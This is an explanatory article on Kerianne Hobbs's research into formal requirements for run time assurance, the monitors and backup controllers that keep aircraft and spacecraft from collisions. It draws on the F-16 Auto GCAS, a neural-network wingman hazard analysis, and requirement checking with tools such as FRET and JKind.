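# Kerianne Hobbs on formal requirements for run time assurance in aircraft and spacecraft collision avoidance

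## Run time assurance and the verification problem it addresses

Run time assurance (RTA) is a method for keeping a vehicle safe when nobody can fully verify its controller. A monitor checks the vehicle as it operates, and a simpler, trusted mechanism overrides any command that would lead to a collision or another forbidden outcome. The untrusted controller may be a human pilot, a complicated autopilot or a neural network. Aerospace engineer Kerianne Hobbs has worked on the method for much of her career. Her 2020 doctoral dissertation and a 2021 conference paper deal with the step before design, which is to state, precisely enough for a computer to check, what such a mechanism must do.

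A recovery over Arizona on 5 May 2016 shows run time assurance at work. A student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, in full afterburner according to *Point of recovery*, the U.S. Air Force's caption to the declassified cockpit video. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the altitude at each radio call from the instructor, who was watching from his own aircraft. He called "two recover" at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time, shouting, at 9,000. An automatic cockpit voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". At about the time of the third radio call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which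 the jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The student later said that he woke to the word "recover", was confused for about a second and then saw the ground coming fast. He pulled on the stick at once, but Thuloweit reports in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the automatic manoeuvre had already begun. In August 2016 the commander of the squadron that tested Auto GCAS credited it with saving four pilots. Castrejon later put the total at 13 lives and 12 aircraft saved in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, an Air Force profile of Hobbs.

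### How the architecture works

In the F-16, the student was the primary controller, which pursues the mission and which nobody relies on to guarantee safety. Auto GCAS supplied a monitor and a backup controller. The aircraft was the plant, the control engineering term for the physical system that receives the commands.

The command in force just before the recovery was, in effect, to keep diving. In an ordinary aircraft, it would go straight to the flight controls. Under RTA, a monitor checks it first. The monitor in Auto GCAS continuously compares a terrain profile, built from onboard elevation data, with the path the aircraft would take if the recovery manoeuvre started now. It uses the recovery path because normal flying often points an aircraft at the ground, and a steep dive is harmless as long as there is room to pull out. While the predicted recovery clears the terrain by a set buffer,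 the pilot's command passes through unaltered. Once the predicted path touches the profile, the backup controller overrides the pilot with an abrupt roll to upright and a pull of about 5 G. It holds that manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe this in general form. The vehicle has a state $x$, which includes its position, speed and orientation. The primary controller computes a desired input $u_{des}$. An RTA mechanism is a function that takes $x$ and $u_{des}$ and returns $u_{act}$, the input the vehicle actually receives. Its first priority is to keep the state within the safety constraints, and its second is to keep $u_{act}$ as close as possible to $u_{des}$.

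The safety constraints alone are a poor guide to when the mechanism should act. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so it violates no constraint, yet no driver could save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the constraint set $C_A$, which holds every state that breaks no rule at present, from the safe set $C_S$ inside it. A state belongs to $C_S$ only if the controller can keep the vehicle there from then on:

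$$x(t_0) \in C_S \implies x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

Their simplest example is a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards an obstacle. Suppose it is at distance $d$, closing at speed $v$, and its thrusters can slow it by at most one unit of speed per unit of time. Stopping takes a distance of $v^2/2$, so the spacecraft is safe exactly when $v^2 \le 2d$. The speed limit is 4 at a distance of 8, and 2 at a distance of 2. Above that limit, a collision is unavoidable. A mechanism that waited until the edge of $C_A$ would act too late, so it intervenes at the edge of $C_S$.

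An engineer can write the edge as a formula for the straight-line spacecraft, but not easily for a fighter over mountains, so Auto GCAS simulates the recovery during flight instead of looking up the answer. Its decisions are therefore only as good as the simulation, and errors tend to grow the further ahead the prediction runs.

Auto GCAS switches from the pilot's command to the backup controller's, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. A filter instead modifies the primary controller's command. The best-known kind, the active set invariance filter (ASIF), solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe command closest to the primary controller's. Switching can be abrupt. Filtering is gentler, but it needs more computation and is harder to understand.

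### Why testing is not enough

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four terms used in showing that a system is fit to fly: verification, validation, assurance and certification. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"). Validation assesses whether it meets its users' needs ("Did we build the right system?"). A ground-avoidance system that met every written requirement but pulled up so early that pilots turned it off would pass verification and fail validation. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence gathered during development, that the system works as intended with limited vulnerability to uncertainty, hazards and threats. Certification determines whether the system conforms to the criteria or standards for its class.

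Commercial aviation sets a very high standard for that evidence. It counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of $10^{-9}$, or about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Flight testing alone cannot supply the evidence, so engineers have to reason from tested cases to untested ones.

That reasoning is sound for a linear system. Doubling the input doubles the response, and the responses to two inputs add when the inputs are applied together, so a few tests determine the behaviour everywhere in between. This does not hold for a nonlinear system. A wing's lift rises steadily as the wing tilts further into the airflow, then collapses at the stall, and the stalling angle cannot be predicted from the steady part of the curve. A neural network can have similarly sharp changes at inputs that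 no designer chose or knows about, so it may pass two tests and still behave badly somewhere between them.

In the abstract of her dissertation, printed in Georgia Tech's *Phd Defense by Kerianne Hobbs* (2020), Hobbs wrote that test and simulation results "cannot be interpolated" over systems with large state spaces or nonlinear dynamics. She said the same of systems that learn or wear out over time, and of systems that operate under high uncertainty or in complex and adversarial surroundings.

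Hobbs's master's thesis, *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System* (published under an earlier name as Gross, 2016), calls exhaustive testing of complex autonomous systems intractable. Its test case was the controller that points a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. Even a coarse grid of ten values for each of three angles and three rotation rates has a million combinations. The thesis used 257 test points, spread as evenly as possible across the possible combinations, alongside formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a design.

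Ten years later, it is still hard to directly prove a neural network safe. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the available proof methods as limited to small state spaces and short time horizons. It also describes a "trust gap" in which operators will not fly a system that has had too little testing, which keeps the system from being tested more.

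### What the safety mechanism changes, and what it leaves alone

RTA makes the problem smaller because an engineer only has to prove that, from any state in $C_S$ and for any command the primary controller might issue, the mechanism's output keeps the vehicle in $C_S$. The engineer does not have to show that the primary controller always chooses well. The proof still holds if someone retrains the network, or replaces it with another controller or a human, because it already covers any command the new controller might issue. This is why Hobbs and colleagues write that the safety check does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the primary controller changes. In Gross's version, the guarantee during operation depends on first checking the backup controller and the decision module that switches to it.

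Changing the vehicle, however, can invalidate the proof. If the straight-line spacecraft has a weaker thruster, its stopping distance grows, which moves the edge of $C_S$, and the old proof no longer holds. The proof also covers only the equations that model the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real vehicle departs significantly from it, and part of their tutorial explains how to build uncertainty into the model for this reason.

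RTA's proponents differ in how they describe the assurance that the primary controller still needs. Mark Mote, second author of the tutorial, told Castrejon that engineers can wrap a potentially unsafe system in something that guarantees safety while knowing "nothing about what's actually at the core" of it. An industry standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers RTA as an alternative to assurance at design time. The tutorial is more cautious, saying that RTA should increase confidence in safety and "not provide a substitute for having some level of confidence" in the primary controller.

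The cautious version is the better guide to practice. Mote's remark is accurate about the proof, which needs no knowledge of the primary controller. But a primary controller that keeps running up to the edge of the safe set relies repeatedly on every sensor reading, buffer and modelling assumption in the safety mechanism. It also gets little done, since a satellite that spends its mission under backup control may be safe but useless. In the 2026 work, Hobbs and colleagues followed the cautious version. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor in the loop and eight with flight hardware before a neural network chose where a CubeSat should point in orbit. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands, which a safety filter would not have reacted to unless it threatened a constraint.

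### Hobbs's work and the gap it addresses

Hobbs came to the subject through the aircraft systems. From 2011 she worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) on projects including Auto GCAS and its counterpart for avoiding other aircraft, and she was part of the Auto GCAS team that won the 2018 Collier Trophy. She published her first results on proving an RTA system correct as Kerianne Gross. In *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control*, Gross, Clark and colleagues (2016) proved that the outputs of the backup controller, the decision module and the combined system never violate a set of safety properties. Those properties described the limits of the satellite's actuators, a much narrower problem than collision avoidance.

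Hobbs defended her dissertation at Georgia Tech on 13 March 2020, with Eric Feron and Glenn Lightsey as advisors. That year she also started a team at AFRL to work on the safety of AI-based control for aircraft and spacecraft. A biography in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) lists her as Safe Autonomy and Space Lead at AFRL. By October 2026 she was leading research on spacecraft autonomy and trust at The Aerospace Corporation.

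The dissertation starts from the problem that engineers generally design RTA systems ad hoc and for one application. Hobbs wrote in the Georgia Tech abstract that they do so even though common elements and requirements recur across applications and domains. A team protecting a satellite from collision would thus have to work out again much of what the Auto GCAS developers had spent decades learning about an F-16.

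Wasted effort is probably the smaller part of the problem. The argument for RTA depends on the safety mechanism being correct, which means that it meets its requirements. If the requirements omit a case, even a flawless proof will cover the wrong thing. Past software development gives reason to worry about such omissions. Gross cites estimates that 70% of software faults enter early in development and that engineers find only 3.5% of those early. Most faults are found after unit testing, when a repair costs 20 to 1,000 times as much.

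Hobbs responded by studying the requirements themselves, using the example of a conceptual spacecraft that manoeuvres autonomously near another. She drew its requirements from Auto GCAS, guidance limits in the spacecraft literature and a structured hazard assessment. She also wrote templates for stating them formally, based on a version of the Simplex architecture that adds human operators, system faults and interlocks (conditions under which the mechanism must not act). She then analysed the resulting requirements with model checking, which automatically searches for behaviour that violates a stated property, and compositional reasoning, which proves properties of a whole system from guarantees about its parts.

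*Formal Specification And Analysis Of Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Run Time Assurance Requirements*, a 2021 IEEE Aerospace Conference paper, presents the spacecraft side of this work. It describes RTA as shifting the burden of assurance from design-time checks on an autonomous controller to a monitor and a high-assurance backup during operation, and as a step beyond alerting systems. The F-16's alerting system worked as intended in May 2016, calling "pull up," but the pilot was in no condition to respond. Regulators and aircraft makers were also considering the shift to RTA. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a 2020 report from research that NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration had sought, applied RTA to a notional electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, with simple software ready to take over from the highly automated software.

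## Finding the requirements for a collision avoidance system

Hobbs started with Auto GCAS, a system that already worked, and looked for requirements that would apply in space as well as in the air. In her Georgia Tech abstract, she also lists the spacecraft literature, a hazard assessment and, less obviously, the process of formal specification as sources. Engineers often discover that a requirement left something out when they have to restate it precisely enough for a computer.

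### What Auto GCAS contributes

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its top-level requirements. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues lists them in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version of the system, gives the same order but words the last requirement as "avoid ground collisions".

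The tutorial lists 20 selected requirements under these headings. Only three are about preventing collisions, and they specify when a recovery starts, when it ends and which manoeuvre the aircraft flies.

Eleven of the requirements come under "do no harm". A recovery must not hurt the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. It must not start during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery and to start one manually. The remaining six requirements come under "do not interfere". The system must stay inactive during landings, let the pilot switch it off or choose a level of protection, notify the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, record each recovery, and use terrain data good enough to avoid needless ones.

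Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's requirements, but the order matters only when requirements conflict. Suppose the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation fail in a dive. If preventing collisions came first, the system would have to attempt a recovery using bad data, and it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Because "do no harm" comes first, the system shuts itself off and leaves the flying to the pilot, who may be alert.

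Ranking collision avoidance above "do not interfere" would cause a slower failure. Engineers would widen the terrain buffers, since every extra foot of margin might prevent some crash, and pilots flying low on purpose would get unnecessary pull-ups. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and then it could not prevent any crashes. According to the FAA VAIL project, repeated false pull-ups could also distract or disorient a pilot, which is one way that working aircraft end up hitting the ground.

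Under this ranking, the system does nothing when it cannot establish that a recovery would help, even though a collision is sometimes coming. The FAA VAIL project reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground under control in the eight years or more since the system was installed. That record shows that a system with this ranking can still protect aircraft well, but not that another order would have done worse. Taken literally, the ranking would favour a system that hardly ever acted, since inaction rarely harms or interferes with anyone, so the developers also needed a number to define when the system should act.

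### How early is too early

Requirements for the collision avoidance system came from pilots. In a 1995 study, they flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and started each recovery when they were no longer comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their own anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre.

The developers measured timing by the "time available", which is zero when a recovery started at that instant would just scrape the ground. They set a limit of 1.5 seconds based on the pilots' responses. A recovery that starts with less time available than this is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. An aircraft descending at 900 feet per second, roughly the rate in the 2016 dive over Arizona, loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

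Any such limit involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections. A false alarm occurs when the system starts a recovery although no collision was going to happen, and a missed detection occurs when it fails to recover from a real threat. With the same sensors and prediction, a larger buffer reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with an elevator door. The door's designers can accept many false alarms, because people can take the stairs, but hardly any failures to detect someone in the doorway.

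Auto GCAS needs a very low rate of false alarms, even though a missed detection can kill the pilot. If a pilot switches the system off after one false alarm, it will miss every later emergency. The developers also let pilots adjust the balance between false alarms and missed detections. A "norm" mode has buffers that suit most flying, and a "min" mode shrinks them for low-level flight, which gives less protection.

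Pilots were more willing to trust the collision avoidance system because it had an off switch, even though a switch like that looks like a weakness in a safety device. They also trusted it more because its recovery resembled what they had been trained to do, and because indicators on the head-up display showed them what it was doing. Test pilots' trust also increased once they knew the system was 98% reliable. An engineer working only from the equations of motion would have missed these requirements, which concern how the system looks and behaves to a person.

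### Faults, interlocks and people

Hobbs's version of the Simplex architecture adds faults, interlocks and human operators to the basic switch. The Auto GCAS requirements show what each addition must monitor and what it is allowed to block.

A fault monitor checks whether the safety mechanism and everything that supplies it with data are working properly. It can monitor a "heartbeat", a regular signal that a component is still running, and test whether incoming values are physically reasonable. If it detects a failure, it blocks the recovery. It must also lift the block when the failure clears, which is a separate requirement in Auto GCAS.

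An interlock monitor checks for pairs of states that must not occur together, such as an elevator moving while its doors are open. For Auto GCAS, a recovery must not occur during aerial refuelling, because an abrupt pull-up beside a tanker could cause a collision.

The human-machine interface sends the pilot's choices to the system and reports the system's status to the pilot. The pilot can use it to block every recovery by turning the system off, interrupt a recovery already under way, or start one that the monitor has not triggered.

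The system should therefore start an automatic recovery only when it predicts a collision, there is no fault, no interlock is active, and the pilot has left the system on. These four yes-or-no conditions make 16 combinations, and exactly one should start a recovery.

### From aircraft to spacecraft

Much of this also applies to spacecraft, but the recovery manoeuvre does not. It varies even among aircraft. The F-16 can rely on a single pull-up because it has enough thrust to climb steeply. The FAA VAIL project uses at least three manoeuvres for slower aircraft, which climb poorly but turn tightly. The fighters' system for avoiding other aircraft uses nine manoeuvres.

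A spacecraft near another one can often be safest when it coasts. Take a chaser near a target in circular orbit, with $x$ the chaser's distance from the target along the line away from Earth and $y$ its distance along the target's path. If the chaser has the right velocity and its thrusters are off, it drifts around the target on an ellipse:

$$x^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}y^2 = b^2.$$

The chaser's closest approach is $b$. If it must stay at least $R_{min}$ away, it can wait safely on any such ellipse with $b \ge R_{min}$. Coasting uses no fuel, so waiting there also meets the second constraint in Hobbs and colleagues' example, that the chaser must not run out of fuel.

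Other spacecraft requirements concern where the vehicle points. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) turns safety requirements from earlier hazard analysis into mathematical constraints for a CubeSat inspecting another spacecraft. The CubeSat must point its antenna at a ground station during scheduled contacts, avoid pointing into forbidden cones, avoid long exposure to unfavourable heating and collect enough sunlight for power. It must also turn gently enough to protect its structure and slowly enough to respond to a new command, and spare its actuators where possible.

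These requirements can conflict. The antenna and the solar panel are on different faces, so turning the antenna towards the ground may turn the panel away from the Sun. McQuinn and colleagues use an ASIF that normally enforces all its constraints at once. When no command can satisfy them all, the filter may relax the less important ones. The penalty for this is so large (they suggest a weight of $10^{12}$) that the filter does it only as a last resort. At least one constraint must never be relaxed. A spacecraft designer therefore has to rank requirements, as the Auto GCAS developers did.

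The range of concerns has stayed much the same. In 2026, Hobbs and colleagues wrote that acceptable spacecraft autonomy must avoid collisions, fuel depletion, structural damage, thermal problems and loss of controllability.

### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

Existing systems and published limits only provide requirements that somebody has already thought of. Engineers can look for others with a hazard assessment. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues carried one out in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. An RTA filter would keep the two apart and keep the wingman inside a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace.

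The wingman would be either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet adapted for testing. It would carry a safety pilot who could take over at any time. A separate envelope protection monitor would hand control to the pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits on quantities such as airspeed, roll or load. The safety pilot would be one of three layers of run time assurance for the network.

Hobbs and her colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers not only component failures but also design errors, human decisions and harmful interactions between parts that each work as intended. Analysts first list the losses they cannot accept and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram which parts send commands or information to which others, and examine each signal. A part can create a hazard by sending a signal in the wrong circumstances, failing to send it when needed,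 sending it too early or too late, or continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon.

They listed five losses for Have Leash: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. They found six hazards, including loss of minimum separation, loss of control, and failure to keep the test data, and turned each into a safety constraint. From interviews with people involved in such tests, they identified 14 common scenarios that could cause a hazard, such as a GPS dropout or a pilot blacking out.

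One chain starts with the loss of an aircraft. A hazard that could cause it is the wingman coming too close to the lead. The RTA filter should prevent this by sending a corrected command to a selector, which passes either that command or the pilot's to the aircraft. The unsafe control action is that the filter fails to provide the corrected command when separation depends on it. This could happen if someone turns the filter off in flight and turns it back on when the wingman is already too close. The resulting requirement is that the interface check for an existing violation and warn the crew before they turn the filter back on.

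The filter guarantees safety only from a state inside the safe set. The off switch, which Auto GCAS pilots valued highly, lets the crew restart the filter outside that set, even if nothing has failed. Requiring an off switch therefore creates the need for another requirement.

Other chains involve more ordinary errors. The filter might send a speed in feet per second to a selector that reads speeds in knots, so a command for 500 feet per second, about 296 knots, becomes a command for 500 knots. The filter's calculation might also overrun its time slot, so the analysts require it to finish within a portion of that slot.

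The analysts also reused what Hobbs had learned from Auto GCAS. They derived the hazard of an excessively aggressive manoeuvre from the "do no harm" requirement in her dissertation. They also require the filter to activate only when necessary, which is equivalent to "do not interfere". This is a small piece of direct evidence for her view that requirements recur across applications.

The appendix has 86 numbered requirements, which the analysts call work in progress. Sixteen concern the filter's output to the selector. Nearly half, 42, concern what the lead aircraft sends to the wingman, because the filter needs the lead's position to keep the wingman away from it. Many of the 42 apply the same checks to position, airspeed, acceleration and other values, so there are fewer than 86 distinct kinds of requirement.

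Many of the requirements also rely on the safety pilot. One of the study's four soft constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced, is to stay out of the lead's jet wash. Crossing it briefly may be harmless, but lingering in it can cause loss of control. The filter does not account for jet wash, so the analysts leave the pilot to watch for it. That is reasonable for a test flight, but an uncrewed operational wingman would need another way to avoid it. Another requirement ends with an instruction to follow a contingency plan that nobody has written yet, and the analysts leave the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms for later design work.

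### What writing a requirement down reveals

The Have Leash documents also show why Hobbs counts formal specification as a source of requirements. One soft constraint has the wingman fly "at or below" the lead's altitude when the two are close, so that the safety pilot can see the lead, but its formula requires the wingman to fly strictly below. A wingman at equal altitude satisfies the written constraint but violates the formula, so someone has to decide which is right. Another constraint limits the closing speed to 10 feet per second, but its formula is only an expression for the speed, without the limit, so no flight could satisfy or violate it.

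Such errors can go unnoticed in prose for a long time. In the appendix, a lead aircraft that detects a bad fuel reading must report it as "an invalid orientation rate". The phrase seems to be left over from the entry on rotation rates, and it also appears under airspeed, acceleration and wind. A human reader skims past it and understands what the analysts meant, but a program written to that requirement would raise the wrong warning.

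Omissions in requirements are harder to spot than errors. One of the selected Auto GCAS requirements prevents a recovery from starting while a supporting subsystem has failed, but leaves open what should happen if the failure occurs during a recovery. Stopping could return control of a diving aircraft to an unconscious pilot, while continuing could mean flying the pull-up on false data. An engineer can read the requirement many times without noticing this gap, but has to fill it before a computer can check the requirement in every state the system might reach.

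## Writing the requirements formally and checking them

A formal requirement that the distance to the obstacle always stay above zero is too weak to use for designing a collision avoidance monitor, because it rules out only states in which the vehicle has already hit something.

If the straight-line spacecraft's thrusters can slow it by at most 1 m/s every second, its speed limit 8 metres from the obstacle is 4 m/s. At 5 m/s it still meets the requirement, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 3 m/s.

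The stronger requirement is to stay in the safe set, with $v^2 \le 2d$ at all times, and an engineer has to show that the backup controller can maintain it. One way is Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues include in their tutorial. Let $h = 2d - v^2$, so that the closing spacecraft is safe while $h \ge 0$. Under mild conditions it is enough to look at the edge, where $h = 0$, and show that $h$ is not falling there. Under full braking, $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ and $v$ shrinks at rate 1, so

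$$\dot h = 2\dot d - 2v\dot v = -2v + 2v = 0.$$

The spacecraft moves along the boundary of the safe set until it stops. With its thrusters off, $\dot h = -2v$, so it leaves the safe set immediately.

### One sentence, two meanings

NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write such a requirement in a restricted English, FRETish, and translates it into temporal logic, the logic of statements about time. Mavridou, in *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, divides a FRETish sentence into scope, condition, component, timing and response. The following example is an illustration, not one of Hobbs's requirements:

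> In autonomous mode, upon edge_reached the RTA shall immediately satisfy backup_on.

The scope is autonomous mode, the condition is "upon edge_reached", the component is the RTA, the timing is "immediately", and the response is that the backup controller is on. Suppose the spacecraft is always in autonomous mode, so that the scope drops out. Let $e$ stand for edge_reached and $b$ for backup_on. Temporal logic adds operators such as $G$ ("at every step from now on") and $X$ ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For a condition with "upon", FRET generates a formula of this form:

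$$(e \to b) \;\land\; G\big((\lnot e \land X e) \to X b\big).$$

The first part covers a spacecraft that starts at the edge, and the second covers every later change of $e$ from false to true. With "whenever" in place of "upon", the formula is simply

$$G(e \to b).$$

Suppose the spacecraft arrives at the edge and stays there for three steps. The "upon" version requires the backup controller only at the first step, so a mechanism could return control to the primary controller at the second, with the spacecraft still at the edge, and meet the requirement. The "whenever" version requires the backup controller at all three steps. But "upon" is the right word for a system that should record one log entry per recovery.

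The difference is often unclear in ordinary English. Mavridou finds this ambiguity in a set of Lockheed Martin test problems. One problem describes an autopilot that pulls up when the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits and the pilot is not in control. Its requirements use "when" to introduce the conditions for changing state, and a reader cannot tell which meaning the engineers intended.

A writer can also get a requirement's timing wrong without noticing. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, note that FRET defaults to "eventually" if the writer leaves the timing field empty. A mechanism could then satisfy the switching requirement even if it turned on the backup controller only after a crash.

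Mavridou also works through an example that takes three drafts. If an aircraft is banked more than 30 degrees when the pilot engages roll hold, the autopilot should set its target to 30 degrees. The first draft would have fixed the target at 30 degrees forever. The last draft improves on this by applying the rule only at the moment the mode begins. However, its condition uses the absolute value of the roll angle, while its response is always positive 30. An aircraft at −40 degrees would therefore get a target of 30 degrees in the opposite direction, which is probably not what anyone wanted, even though the formula is unambiguous.

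### When two requirements conflict

Suppose the spacecraft also has an interlock that forbids a recovery during refuelling. If $i$ means that the interlock is active, the requirement is $G(i \to \lnot b)$. If the spacecraft reaches the edge while refuelling, the backup controller must be on under one requirement and off under the other.

The two requirements are still consistent in a weak sense, because a system can satisfy both as long as $e$ and $i$ never occur together. But the mechanism does not decide whether they do. Realizability is the stricter test: could any system meet all the requirements whatever its environment does? This pair fails it. One repair is to give the interlock priority:

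$$G(i \to \lnot b), \qquad G\big((e \land \lnot i) \to b\big).$$

This follows the order in Auto GCAS, where "do no harm" outranks preventing a collision. The drawback is that no requirement now protects a spacecraft that reaches the edge while refuelling. If that is unacceptable, the engineer needs another requirement, perhaps that refuelling must not begin near the edge. The repaired pair also allows a mechanism that runs the backup controller whenever there is no interlock. A third formula, $G(\lnot e \to \lnot b)$, rules that out and is a strict version of "do not interfere".

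The engineer also has to add the assumption that the spacecraft starts inside the safe set, and then find a way to protect that assumption, such as the warning that the Have Leash analysts wanted before the crew restarts the filter.

Omissions of this kind turned up throughout a recent project on a robot that helps people dress. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) turned 146 requirements in ordinary English into 117 distinct FRETish ones. When they checked realizability, several groups of requirements failed at the first step because nobody had stated what could be true when the robot started. The checker timed out on other groups and crashed on one. It also found that a requirement for the robot to confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk conflicted with two others that made it use several modes of communication first. Chakraborty and colleagues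 proposed a revision and ran the check again, but they do not report whether this resolved the conflict.

Realizability checking has other limits. Mavridou lists nonlinear expressions as a difficulty, and no algorithm can decide every case for systems with infinitely many states. FRET helps by splitting a large set of requirements into groups that share no variables and checking each group separately. But it drops probabilities before the check, so the check could not establish whether any mechanism can meet a limit on false alarms.

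Much of the benefit seems to come earlier, from the conversations needed to write the requirements formally. Chakraborty and colleagues spent about ten hours over ten weeks asking an expert on the dressing robot what its requirements meant. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. Farrell and colleagues did four case studies, and in the one on an aircraft engine controller, 14 requirements grew to 42 after they talked with the industrial partner and looked at the test cases. Both projects support Hobbs's view that writing a formal specification helps generate requirements, though neither compared it with an equally careful review in plain English.

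### Checking a design against its requirements

Realizability means only that some system could meet the requirements. Model checking tests a particular model against them and, if it finishes, produces a proof or a counterexample. Gacek, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe one such model checker, JKind, in *The JKind Model Checker*. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota developed JKind, and several tools in this field use it.

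JKind runs several methods in parallel. One searches forward from the model's starting states for the shortest sequence of steps that violates the property. Another tries to prove by induction that if the property has held for some number of consecutive steps, it must hold at the next.

Induction can fail to prove a true property. A spacecraft 1 metre from the obstacle and closing at 5 m/s satisfies $d > 0$, but it will crash within a quarter of a second. A correct mechanism would never let the spacecraft reach that state, but $d > 0$ doesn't exclude it, so the induction fails. The condition that defines the safe set, $v^2 \le 2d$, does exclude it. A backup controller that brakes in time keeps this condition true from one moment to the next, so the induction succeeds. JKind can sometimes generate such a condition automatically.

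JKind could not check this requirement directly because it uses linear arithmetic, which allows sums of variables and multiplication by constants but not products of two variables, such as $v^2$. An engineer can replace the formula with a yes-or-no variable, edge_reached. JKind can then prove that the mechanism switches whenever edge_reached is true, but not that edge_reached becomes true in time, which depends on the physics and needs a separate proof.

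A proof may also depend on fewer requirements than it appears to. For each property it proves, JKind can list a small set of model equations that is enough to prove it. SpeAR (Specification and Analysis of Requirements), a tool that runs on JKind, uses these lists to find requirements that no property depends on. Such a requirement may be unnecessary, or the property that needs it may be missing.

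Large models are also hard to check because the number of possible states multiplies with every component. Compositional reasoning avoids some of that growth by giving each component a contract specifying what it guarantees if certain assumptions hold. One component's guarantee becomes the next one's assumption. Hobbs and colleagues recommend this approach for RTA in answer to the question "who checks the checker?", because engineers can verify the simple parts of a Simplex system one at a time.

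For the straight-line spacecraft, the sensor might guarantee distance readings accurate to within half a metre. The monitor assumes this accuracy, subtracts half a metre from every reading, and guarantees a switch to the backup controller before the spacecraft leaves the safe set. The backup controller assumes the switch happens in time and guarantees full braking. Together the contracts rule out a collision, and a team can change the sensor without repeating the other proofs as long as the new one meets the same guarantee. But if glare throws a reading off by a metre, the spacecraft can still crash even though the monitor and backup controller work exactly as proved. A contract that limits a speed without specifying its unit would also allow the confusion between knots and feet per second that worried the Have Leash analysts.

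### What Hobbs's team used, and what it proved

Hobbs's early work used SpeAR for requirements and AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment, for compositional proofs about a system's architecture. Both tools rely on JKind. Her master's thesis includes results from both and from Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial tool that she applied to individual components. She was also one of four contacts on *SpeAR Specification and Analysis of Requirements*, a poster for the tool. According to the poster, SpeAR does not support precise timing mechanisms, and model checking limits the size of what users can analyse. The lack of precise timing matters for a collision avoidance system because a difference of a second and a half determines whether an intervention is a rescue or a nuisance.

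SpeAR provides sentence patterns much like FRETish. In an example from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), a pump must be on and a valve closed while a tank's low-level sensor is off:

`while (low_sensor == #OFF) :: always (pump_state == #ON and valve_state == #CLOSED)`

The laboratory also reports that it applied its patterns to 90% of the Auto GCAS requirements. This is good evidence that a small set of patterns can express most of what a real collision avoidance system must do, but it does not mean that anyone proved 90% of the requirements.

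The CubeSat work progressed from formal requirements to proofs. In her thesis, Gross formally defined thirteen hypothetical requirements for the satellite's pointing controller. She chose a nonlinear model to strain the tools and show where they needed improvement. Formal methods did not cover everything, so she combined them with simulation and a mathematical analysis of feasibility. The proofs by Gross and colleagues concern the limits of the satellite's actuators, which probably made them easier. A designer can keep a command within its limits by clipping it, and proving that the clipping works requires no knowledge of how the satellite turns, whereas proving that two spacecraft stay apart requires the equations of motion, which contain the nonlinear terms.

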